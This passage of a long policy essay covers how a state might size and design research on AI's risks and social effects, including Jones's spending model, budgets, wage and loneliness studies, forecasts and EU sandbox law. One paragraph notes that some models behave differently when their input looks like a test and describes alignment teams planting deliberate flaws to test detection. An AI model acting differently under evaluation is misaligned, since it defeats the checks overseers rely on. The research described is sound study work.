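Here *δ* is the risk, *η* is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by one percent, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With cautious values of 0.01 for both *η* and *δ*, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent, so spending should be a little under 1.8 percent of GDP.

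The fuller version lets the effect of money shrink as spending grows. Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent, that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would still leave a risk of 0.67 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

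| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, percent of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5 |

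Jones then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent.

That leaves fewer than 2 percent of the runs between zero and 1 percent of GDP, so a modest programme is almost never the best choice in the model. Either spending reduces the risk enough to justify enormous amounts, or it isn't effective enough to be worth starting. Jones's rule is that spending should be zero if the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP, times the number of years, times what people would pay to remove the removable risk, is less than one. With the main assumptions, this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it would be 0.3, and society should spend nothing.

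The weakest assumption is the one about how effective the research is. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a billion dollars of research removes, and Jones draws effectiveness at random, treating nearly every value between useless and excellent as equally likely. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) also objects that such work assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Anyone who doubts this can lower the risk in the model, and the table shows that the recommended spending then falls quickly.

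Growiec and Prettner's related model, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), implies even higher spending. They find that society should give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. But that figure is what it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely, which no research programme can do.

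Both models concern extinction risk, and the spending in them could go to anything that lowers that risk, including slowing development. They support a large effort on future systems if a government believes the effort will work. They don't cover how much to spend on studying AI's effects on workers or pupils.

### What governments spend now

Actual budgets are very far from any of these figures.

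| Jurisdiction | Testing and safety research | Research on social effects |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | An additional £120 million for its institute (2026) | £10 million a year on jobs and industry (2026) |
| United States | Up to $10 million for its institute (2024) | Not separately visible |
| Canada | $50 million to expand its institute (2026) | Within Statistics Canada's existing programme |
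| European Union | Not separately visible; the AI Office is part of the European Commission | Not separately visible |
| Japan | Not separately visible; the institute is part of a government IT agency | Not separately visible |
| South Korea | Not separately visible; the institute is part of a state research centre | Not separately visible |

The rows are hard to compare because the British and Canadian sums for testing are totals, while the £10 million is a yearly rate. An empty-looking cell means the money is part of a larger budget and outsiders can't easily separate it.

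Private investors put about $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, $4.5 billion into British ones and $1.3 billion into South Korean ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Governments also spend much more on promoting AI than on studying its long-term effects. In July 2026 the United States pledged $5 billion for using AI in scientific research, while a White House official told Congress that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

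Britain increased its funding after security incidents in the preceding months put pressure on governments. The incidents involved OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Slow effects on work and learning rarely produce an incident, so research on them is less likely to attract funding this way.

### One state, three rules

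Take a state that spends 300 million a year on AI research and has an economy of 500 billion.

| Rule | Calculation | Yearly sum |
|---|---|---|
| The genome programme's floor | 5 percent of 300 million | 15 million |
| Bengio and colleagues' call | One-third of 300 million | 100 million |
| One percent of GDP, after Jones | 1 percent of 500 billion | 5 billion |

The largest sum is more than 300 times the smallest and nearly 17 times the state's AI research budget. The three sums would pay for different things, so they aren't estimates of the same cost. Fifteen million would pay for two or three good long-term studies of people. A hundred million could pay for those studies and a serious testing institute. Five billion would pay for a national programme the size of a large ministry.

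The GDP rule fits this state worst. Jones's figures describe the United States, whose economy is about sixty times larger if the 500 billion is in dollars. If the small state acts alone, its spending reduces a worldwide risk by about a sixtieth as much, so the 3 in Jones's rule becomes 0.05. Because that is well below one, the best choice in the model for a small state that cares only about its own people is to spend nothing. The case for contributing then depends on an agreement in which other countries also pay, or on concern for people elsewhere.

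### When a study pays for itself

A ministry can also start from the decisions it expects to make. Suppose a study costs 20 million, and the state is about to spend heavily on AI tutors for its schools. If the findings would let ministers choose a better programme, worth 1 billion more to the country, the study pays when

*p* × 1 billion > 20 million

where *p* is the chance that the study leads to the better choice. It breaks even at 2 percent. If the improvement were worth only 100 million, the chance would have to exceed 20 percent.

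Even a 2 percent chance of changing the decision depends on several things going right. Say there is a 20 percent chance that the planned programme is the wrong one, a 50 percent chance that the study would show this clearly, and a 20 percent chance that ministers would then change the plan. Multiplying these gives 2 percent. If a duty to reply raised the last figure to 40 percent, the same study would be worth twice as much, for almost no extra money. The genome programme's weak link to policy reduced the value of its research in the same way.

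Delay also lowers the value of a study. If the benefit arrives ten years after the state pays and the treasury discounts benefits at 3 percent a year, 1 billion is worth about 744 million today and the break-even chance rises to 2.7 percent. A study finished after the schools have signed a ten-year contract may be worth nothing for that decision.

The billion is the weak point, because officials have to guess it before they know the answer. They should write down the guess and the decision it refers to, so that others can dispute it. A ministry that does this for ten proposed studies will usually find a few that pass easily and several that could not change any decision. It can use this list to decide when to spend more than the floor, which is there in case a ministry never makes one.

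### Too few researchers

Funding can also grow faster than the number of people who know how to use it. The genome law makes an exception for this. According to the text at FindLaw, the 5 percent rule does not apply in a year when the director certifies to two congressional committees that too few suitable proposals have come in. This exception is better than forcing the institute to fund bad work, and it requires the director to put the claim in writing.

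The programme also trained its own researchers, spending about $4 million on training in 2020, or 18 percent of its budget. Few people in 1990 could have run a study of genetic testing and the law, but thirty years of steady funding produced a field of researchers who can.

A state that suddenly raised this spending from almost nothing to one-third of its AI research budget would mostly bid up salaries or pay existing teams to rename their projects. The state with 300 million could start at 5 million, rise to 15 million over three years, and reserve a fifth for training. Unspent money should carry over to the next year, because a ministry that would otherwise lose it will spend it even without a good use for it.

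A survey agency can make the first measurements with its current staff, before today's students have trained as researchers, and store the results for them to use.

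## Choosing what to study and how

The question a survey agency chooses to study largely determines its method. Employers report wages to the tax authorities, so a study of pay can use existing records. But researchers have to test twelve-year-olds to find out whether they can plan an essay without help. Urgency also matters, and the World Internet Conference recommends testing before release where the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse.

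| Question | Main method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does AI change jobs and wages? | Official registers, combined with a survey of who uses AI | Pay, hours and job changes, without relying on anyone's memory | Skills and stress, or effects that reach users and non-users alike |
| Does AI change how children develop, or make people dependent? | A cohort: the same people, measured repeatedly | Whether the use or the change came first | Cause with certainty, since families choose how much AI to use |
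| Does AI change who holds power in institutions? | Repeated surveys and case studies | Trends across many organisations, and how the change happened in a few | Whether those few are typical |
| Is a new model dangerous? | Model testing | What the model does under test | That it lacks an ability, or how later models will behave |
| Can people keep control of stronger systems? | Alignment research | Whether a method works on existing models | Whether it will still work on much stronger ones |
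| When might such systems arrive? | Forecasting | What informed people expect, and how far they disagree | What will happen |

Effects on institutions are probably the hardest to measure. Suppose staff in a country's benefits offices overrule the AI system in 8 percent of cases in 2027 and in 2 percent in 2032. A repeated survey would show the fall, but not whether the system had improved or the staff had stopped checking. A researcher who spends a month in one office and re-examines 300 decisions could find out which, though only for that office. Researchers could also use the survey to ask each office how long it could keep working if its supplier withdrew, which is a rough measure of the supplier's power.

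Research on future systems has a different weakness, since its tests may miss a model's abilities or flaws. A model that fails a test of hacking ability may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right instructions. Some models also behave differently when their input looks like a test. In alignment research, a team can train a deliberate flaw into a model and check whether another team's methods detect it, but a flaw that arises by accident in a stronger model may be harder to find.

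Randomised trials, in which researchers decide by lot who gets what, establish cause better than any method in the table. They are usually short, however, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign children to ten years with or without AI. (Staged rollouts, which the next section covers, get round part of this problem.)

Three studies with thousands of participants between them show how far these methods have got.

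### Danish workers and their pay

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) is the most thorough study so far of chatbots and wages. It updates a paper first circulated in 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Working with Statistics Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and again in late 2024. They invited 115,000 workers each time and received about 25,000 complete responses. The second-round respondents worked at 7,000 workplaces. Because everyone invited was in the official registers, the two economists could match answers about chatbots to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024.

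Humlum and Vestergaard then compared how users and non-users had fared since the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose accountants who use chatbots earned 40,000 kroner a month before the launch and 43,000 two years later, while those who don't went from 38,000 to 41,000. The users earn more throughout, but both groups gained 3,000, so the estimated effect is zero. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without chatbots, and Humlum and Vestergaard checked that the groups had changed similarly before the launch.

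The estimated effects on pay and hours were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2 percent, even among people who used chatbots every day. But about 17 percent of users in workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and users were more likely to have changed occupation. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other workers, but too few switched to shift the average.

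This is good evidence about the first two years, but of little use for predicting the tenth. The records end before AI agents came into wide use. The method also misses effects that are the same for users and non-users. If chatbots held down pay across a whole occupation, both groups would lose equally and the estimate would still be zero. Non-users do seem to be affected, since 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from dealing with their students' use of it.

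American data are more worrying. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites payroll records showing that, in the 20 percent of occupations most exposed to AI, employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 6 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment of older workers rose. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes, but it was no steeper at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. That makes chatbots a less likely cause in Denmark, although employers could also be hiring fewer junior workers because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it yet. A state needs several more years of the same records to tell these explanations apart.

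### Four weeks with a chatbot

A register contains no information about loneliness, so Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of subject (personal, impersonal or anything the person liked). Seven of the eleven researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

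At the end of the study, participants were on average slightly less lonely but spent less time with other people. Neither change can be attributed to the chatbot, because there was no comparison group without one, and a holiday or a change of season could have had the same effect. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the minimum, so lonelier people may have chosen to chat more.

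Only the comparisons between the nine groups rest on random assignment. After Fang and colleagues adjusted for chatting time, people with either voice were less lonely than people with text, and those given personal subjects were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could talk about anything. The differences were small, with loneliness coefficients of 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. The adjustment also makes them harder to attribute to the assigned conditions alone, because chatting time itself differed between the groups.

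The participants averaged 40 years of age and 5.3 minutes of chatting a day, so the results provide little evidence about a fourteen-year-old who talks to a companion for two hours every night. Fang and colleagues say that four weeks may be too short to capture longer-term effects. The trial is most useful for designing a longer one, which should include a group without a chatbot and measure dependence before anyone starts, because this trial first measured it after a week of use.

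### One summer in sixteen countries

The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68 percent had asked AI for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

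The researchers warn that they can't tell whether loneliness leads people to use AI, AI affects their social lives, or something else explains both. Each person answered only once, and a larger sample would not have solved this problem. The percentages are also less reliable than the sample size suggests. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) reports that the samples in 14 of the countries were not random, so they may over-represent people who like answering online surveys. The philanthropic fund of Pinterest, a social media company, supported the work.

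Home life had a much stronger link with wellbeing than online habits did. Young people with comfortable family finances, a safe home and a good relationship with a parent or other carer rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a ten-point scale than those with none of these. Researchers studying AI companions could easily mistake the effects of an unhappy home for those of a chatbot if they did not record these circumstances.

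Researchers usually survey the same people repeatedly to find out what came first. Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, an article on an app company's website, describes a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use. If that account is accurate, both explanations are partly right. Longer studies can also produce unexpected results. Hales, in *Social Media and Teen Self-Esteem*, followed 653 teenagers for three years and found that early social media use was associated with higher self-esteem among girls, and was not associated with less time with friends.

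### Models change faster than children grow

A girl who joins a cohort study in 2027 at age eleven will be 21 in 2037 and will have used perhaps a dozen generations of AI, most of them no longer on sale. If she writes badly, the researchers will know that something in that decade may have harmed her writing, but a minister in 2037 will want to know about the products on sale then.

The problem appears even over short periods. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about ChatGPT in their 2023 survey, but a year later they had to widen the questions to all chatbots, including ones employers had customised. Many employers at first restricted ChatGPT, but by late 2024 only about 6 percent banned chatbots outright.

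A long study of AI may stay useful after the products it covers have gone if it records which tasks people hand over, because some effects probably depend more on that than on the model. A child who lets AI write the first draft gets less practice in planning than one who writes the draft and asks for comments, whichever model they use. Critics who consider long studies pointless would be right if every model affected people in its own way.

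**Recording model versions.** Researchers should record the product, the model, the date, whether the child typed or spoke, and what the child used it for. People remember these details poorly, so it is better to ask families for a copy of their usage history than to rely on a questionnaire. Researchers also need a dated list of changes from the developer, because a developer can change a model without changing its name. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers it uses to compute its answers), a public archive can keep a copy for later tests.

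If a study recruits new participants each year, researchers can compare children of the same age who grew up with different AI. The table shows the ages of three of the yearly groups.

| Year of joining | Age in 2027 | Age in 2029 | Age in 2031 | Age in 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| 2029 | – | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| 2031 | – | – | 11 | 13 |

Along a row, researchers can see how the same children develop. They can also compare 13-year-olds in 2029, 2031 and 2033. If those who use AI for first drafts fall behind by the same amount each time, the habit probably matters more than the model. If the gap appears only in 2033, something new has happened, though it may not involve AI. A child's age always equals the year minus the year of birth, so no statistical method can fully separate the effects of age, generation and year. A school reform in 2032, for example, could look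 the same as a new model. Comparing regions that adopted the reform at different times would help tell them apart.

New participants also replace those who drop out. A cohort of 5,000 that loses 5 percent of its members a year has about 3,000 left after ten years. That is still enough to detect a difference between two equal groups of about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread), provided the families who left resemble those who stayed. They often don't, because families under strain are more likely to leave.

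A research team should publish its main outcomes and method of analysis before the data arrive, and then report all of those outcomes. A team that chooses which results to emphasize afterwards will usually find something to report, even if AI has no effect. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

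The measures should also stay the same over time. A good core test might be an essay that pupils write in 40 minutes without AI, marked by people who don't know which pupils normally use AI. A state that stops measuring this skill won't know whether it has declined, even though some people may consider it as outdated as long division by 2037. A reasonable compromise is to keep three-quarters of the questions fixed and use the rest for whatever is new.

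Adding such questions to surveys that already run every year costs little. Internet Matters' *Children's Wellbeing in a Digital World* (2026) is the fifth report in a British series that tracks how technology affects children. A series like this can show that the average has shifted, but researchers have to interview the same children again to learn which of them changed.

### Two forecasts of different events

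How much a state should spend on ten-year studies also depends on how soon AI might change beyond recognition, and here forecasters disagree widely.

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that an AI company would rather rely on its AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

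In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). Its main question was when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming that it happens this century.

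The two groups' forecasts for 2027 and 2047 concern different events, and both could turn out right, because an AI company could replace its researchers long before AI outperforms good judges, diplomats and psychotherapists. The panel also expected fast progress in software. The median superforecaster thought that AI would complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

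The disagreement is still real, because AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks could do nearly everything the panel was asked about, and the AI Futures Project thinks such AI is about as likely as not within 13 months.

Neither group's record is good enough to settle the matter. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable points had run at about 65 percent of the speed in their scenario, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and Lifland and colleagues accept that they may have made modelling errors. The panel answered before this evidence existed and might answer differently now.

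### A portfolio for either forecast

A ten-year cohort study that starts in 2027 will finish in 2037, ten years after the earlier forecast date and ten years before the later one. A ministry that can't tell which forecast is better should favour research that would be useful in either case. The shares below are a reasonable starting point for a state without a leading AI developer.

| Part of the portfolio | Share | If AI changes radically in 2027 | If that takes until the 2040s |
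|---|---|---|---|
| First measurements and yearly series: registers, school tests, surveys of agencies | 30% | The last record of work and schooling before the change | The start of a twenty-year series |
| A cohort with new participants each year | 25% | Yearly readings, though the later ones may describe a very different world | The main evidence on children and dependence |
| Short trials and quick surveys | 15% | Results within months, while ministers can still act | Clues about what the cohort should measure |
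| Model testing and alignment research | 20% | The most urgent work | Time to improve methods and train people |
| Reserve | 10% | Extra testing, or urgent work on job losses | Questions that nobody foresaw |

More than half goes to measuring people and institutions because nobody can do this work later, however capable AI becomes. So the yearly series is worth starting even for someone who believes the shorter forecast.

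Spending 20 percent on testing and alignment is probably enough for a small state, which can use the larger institutes' tests, though someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI could object that it is too little. A state that hosts a leading developer should spend a larger share, since it can get access to models that nobody else can test. It might spend 45 percent on testing and alignment, 25 percent on the yearly series, and 10 percent each on the cohort, short trials and the reserve.

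The ministry should also write down in advance what would make it change the shares. For example, if the national safety institute concludes that AI has replaced most human researchers at a leading company, the ministry would move the reserve and half the money for short trials to testing within 60 days, raising testing's share from 20 to 37.5 percent. Funding for the cohort and the yearly series would not change.

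Forecasters can help to choose such triggers. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, if certain hypothetical events happened first. Eighteen people are too few to produce firm numbers, but the ministry should watch for any event they agree would have major effects, and it can study the events whose effects they disagree about.

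### Who sets the agenda

Ministers can legitimately help choose the questions, since they spend public money and have to act on the answers. But they may choose questions that favour the answers they want. A labour minister with an adoption target, for example, can ask whether AI raises productivity in firms that adopt it without asking about the people those firms stopped hiring. Interested politicians can narrow a research agenda just as easily, as Senator Banks's list of questions about China showed.

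British law offers a workable boundary. The Haldane principle, which Parliament put into the Higher Education and Research Act 2017, holds that decisions on individual research proposals are best taken after experts have evaluated the proposals' quality and likely impact, for example through peer review. Ministers may still set broad priorities. Under this approach, a minister could ask for a study of how AI tutors affect poorer pupils and set its budget and deadline, but should have no say in who does the study, which pupils it covers, what counts as harm or when the results come out.

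If researchers make all the choices, long-running studies may be neglected, because researchers need publications and a new experiment on a new model is easier to publish than the ninth year of the same school test. Yearly tests therefore need protected funding, even when their results are no longer interesting.

A country can draw on two international documents when deciding what to study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on misuse, malfunctions, and AI's effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. It is a good guide to where evidence is thin, but it leaves each government to set its own priorities. The Singapore Consensus is closer to a research agenda, and a safety institute could take its programme almost directly from it.

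A sensible procedure would use both. Every two years, the research agency could publish a list of about twenty candidate questions drawn from the two documents and from schools, unions, hospitals and the public. An independent panel would rank them by how much harm is at stake, how little anyone knows about the answer, and whether an answer could change a decision. The minister could raise the rank of up to four questions, but would have to publish the reasons and could not remove any questions.

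Some questions need answers in less than two years. Besides its long reports, the US National Academies has carried out a "rapid expert consultation" on what recent advances in AI mean for cybersecurity, according to Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*. A quick review like this can only collect what experts already know. It works well when the evidence exists but is scattered, but it would not have shown how chatbots affect children.

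### Access to company data

Researchers can get AI companies' usage records in three ways, each with a drawback.

Researchers can work with a company. Fang and colleagues, whose co-authors included OpenAI staff, collected more than 300,000 messages. But a company can decline to help with the next study, and readers will wonder which questions it would have refused. A written agreement reduces this problem if it lets the company check the paper for personal data and trade secrets but not delay or change the findings.

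A legislature can instead order companies to give researchers access to data. Under Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must give vetted researchers data for studying certain risks to society. This duty covers a chatbot only if it counts as one of those services, so a state that wants data on chatbots should name them in its own law.

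Participants can also donate their data. Many chatbots let users download their own history, and European data protection law gives people a right to a copy. With donated data, researchers have the participants' consent and don't need the company's permission. However, people with something embarrassing in their history are less likely to share it, and they may matter most in a study of dependence.

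Even with full access to company records, researchers would need other data. AI companies have published statistics on how people use their products, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard point out that their survey covers all chatbots and includes people who use none. A company doesn't know how its non-users are doing, or whether a user later lost a job or failed an exam. The best design combines each person's usage history with their official records, inside a secure system that lets approved researchers analyse the data without taking copies away.

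Linking records in this way usually requires the participant's permission. Researchers should ask at the first interview for permission to link school, health and employment records, including ones added later, because many participants will have moved or lost interest by the time researchers know which records they need.

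## Running controlled use so that it yields evidence

A staged rollout, such as giving AI agents to some colleges a year before the others, is probably the most practical way to promote AI and study it at the same time. But officials have to plan the comparison before the rollout begins. Suppose an education ministry wants to introduce an AI tutor in 120 secondary schools this way.

### From entry to follow-up

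Before it admits any school, the ministry should write down which decision the trial is for, what result would change that decision, and how schools could go back to working without the tutor. Each school should then agree to accept either starting date and to let researchers test its pupils. If schools could insist on starting first, the keenest would all join the early group, and researchers would be comparing keen schools with reluctant ones.

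Limits on use keep mistakes small and make the results easier to interpret. The ministry might allow the tutor only for mathematics and essay planning, for up to three hours a week, with no access to health or disciplinary records. The contract should also forbid the supplier from changing the model during the year without notice, because the researchers could otherwise be studying two different products.

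Human supervision is useful only if the supervisors notice errors, and the ministry can check whether they do. Once a term, researchers could slip 20 faulty pieces of feedback into the batch from the AI tutor that teachers review before pupils see it. If teachers catch 15 in October and 8 in May, they are probably checking less carefully as they get used to the tutor.

Pupils in all 120 schools should take the same baseline tests, at least one of them without AI. The ministry should draw lots only after these tests, so that no school prepares its pupils differently because it knows its group. Sixty schools then start using the tutor and sixty wait. Researchers should compare the groups as the lottery divided them, including pupils in the early schools who never opened the tutor. Otherwise they would be comparing willing users with everybody else.

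The ministry also needs to decide in advance who may suspend the tutor and on what evidence. Dangerous advice to a pupil or a leak of pupils' records should be enough on its own to justify suspension. The ministry should be more cautious about acting on test scores. If researchers check them five times during the year and stop at the first difference that passes the usual 5 percent test, they have about a 14 percent chance of reacting to a difference that is only luck. Using a stricter threshold for the early checks lowers that chance.

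When the trial ends, the ministry can expand the tutor, change it, test it for longer or withdraw it. It should publish beforehand how it will decide, for example that it will expand the tutor only if mathematics improves and writing without AI does not get noticeably worse. Researchers should test the same pupils again a year or more later, because some gains fade and some losses take time to appear.

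### Which laws require measurement

The European Union's AI Act covers part of this sequence. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which a developer tests a new system under agreed conditions. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect six days earlier and moved it to 2 August 2027.

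Many member states would have missed the old deadline for setting up a sandbox. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a research note for the European Parliament, cites an August 2025 count in which only Spain had a working sandbox and 16 of the 27 member states had announced no plans for one. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the AI Act.

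In a sandbox, the developer and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The current text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, also requires authorities to write annual reports on incidents and lessons, and to publish those reports or extracts from them. The full exit report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree.

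Article 57 does not require a baseline measurement or a comparison group. One of its five aims is "evidence-based regulatory learning"; the others are legal certainty, shared good practice, innovation and faster market access. Article 58 (European Commission, *Article 58*) calls for sandboxes to help develop tools for testing accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But these are properties of the system, and a perfectly accurate AI tutor could still leave pupils unable to plan an essay.

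The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), which sets out more detailed rules, leaves the same gap. Authorities would select projects by criteria such as innovation, economic viability and contribution to the public interest. Exit reports would cover legal questions, serious incidents and good practice, and follow-up would be voluntary. The rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, commented on them.

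Article 59 allows developers to reuse some personal data in a sandbox, under strict conditions. One condition, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), is that the processing may not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned. This protection is sensible, but it means that such a test measures accuracy rather than effects on people. A benefits office could run a new system on old claims and count its mistakes, but could not learn under this article how claimants fare when the office relies on it.

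Article 60 comes closest to the sequence above. It covers tests of high-risk systems on real people, outside a sandbox and before the systems go on the market. The law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER VI* reproduces its conditions as they stood before the 2026 amendment, which extended the article to AI in products such as medical devices. The developer needs an approved test plan and qualified people to oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or ignore the system's decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must fix the problem at once or suspend the test. When the test ends, the developer must report the final outcomes to the authority.

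Under Article 61, participants must normally give informed consent after being told the aims and conditions of the test, including its expected duration (Springlex, *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions*, 2024). They may withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. Researchers should therefore recruit more people than they need and check whether withdrawals differ between the groups.

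A test under Article 60 may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. The limit protects people from an unapproved product, but it rules out any direct study of the effects of five years of use. If the tutor is already on the market, a ministry can usually run a longer trial under ordinary education and data protection law.

The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, is much less specific. Article 13 calls on each party to enable, as appropriate, controlled environments for developing and testing AI under official supervision, but a state could comply without measuring anything.

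Section 1534 of the American defence act for fiscal 2026 uses "sandbox" in a different sense, to mean a secure, isolated computing environment where military staff can try AI tools without affecting operational systems. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534 ("Digital sandbox environments for artificial intelligence")* (2025), the Secretary of Defense had to set up a task force by 1 April 2026 to coordinate these environments. The task force has to list common needs and existing tools, save money through joint licences, speed up security approvals and write guidance for users. It had to brief Congress on its goals by 1 August and will end on 1 January 2030. It has no duty to find out whether the environments improved anyone's work. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* accurately lists the sandboxes under faster AI adoption.

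| Law | What it makes easier | What somebody must report | Baseline or comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 57 and 58 | Testing and legal compliance under supervision | Results and lessons at exit; incidents and lessons every year | Not required |
| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Testing on consenting people for up to a year | Serious incidents and final outcomes | Not required |
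| Council of Europe convention, Article 13 | Setting up controlled environments | Nothing specific | Not required |
| US defence act, section 1534 | Trying and learning to use AI tools | A briefing on goals | Not required |

A European authority can seek better evidence without waiting for an amendment. It has to agree to each sandbox plan, so it can ask for a baseline measurement before agreeing. The main objection is the added burden. Marcelin cites a World Bank report warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits, and a start-up with six employees may stay away if it has to run a trial. The authority could reserve the requirement for systems likely to affect many people and pay for the measurement.

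### Swedish cancers and British start-ups

Researchers in Sweden did much of what these laws leave out when they tested AI in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups of roughly equal size. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, as is standard. In the other group, AI sorted the scans into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

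Screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it. False alarms did not increase, since screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women without cancer in both groups.

To calculate what share of cancers screening had found, the researchers also had to count the ones it had missed. They therefore waited up to two years after the scans to see which women were diagnosed with cancer between screenings. These "interval cancers" were the trial's main outcome.

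The trial also had to follow women past screening day to show whether AI was only helping radiologists find more cancers that grow too slowly to ever harm the patient. If it was, detection would have risen, but just as many women would have developed a cancer that screening had missed.

Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The counts were small, about 82 cancers against 93, and the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with a range from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more.

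The researchers had planned for an uncertain result by deciding in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 percent. The upper limit was 18 percent, so it passed narrowly. The evidence therefore supports using AI to save radiologists' time without missing many more cancers, and gives some hope that it misses fewer. There were also fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75 against 89), although Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description.

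These results do not show whether women will live longer, or whether radiologists who use AI for ten years become worse at reading scans without it. A screening programme could investigate the second question cheaply by giving each radiologist a similar test every year, such as reading 50 old scans without AI.

The evidence that sandboxes work is of a different kind. Marcelin notes that studies credit them with reducing legal uncertainty and raising venture investment. Britain introduced the idea in 2016 for financial technology, and economists who studied the British scheme measured how much money firms raised. This is a reasonable measure if the purpose is to help start-ups, and investors may well take admission to a sandbox as a sign of quality.

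However, fundraising does not show whether the public benefited. A firm whose app persuades people to borrow more than they can repay might attract investors more easily than one whose app helps them save. To measure public benefit, the regulator would have needed to track customers' debts, savings and complaints for a few years and compare them with those of similar people who used other products. A government that cites the success of financial sandboxes to justify AI sandboxes is therefore relying on evidence about investment.

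### An AI tutor in 120 schools

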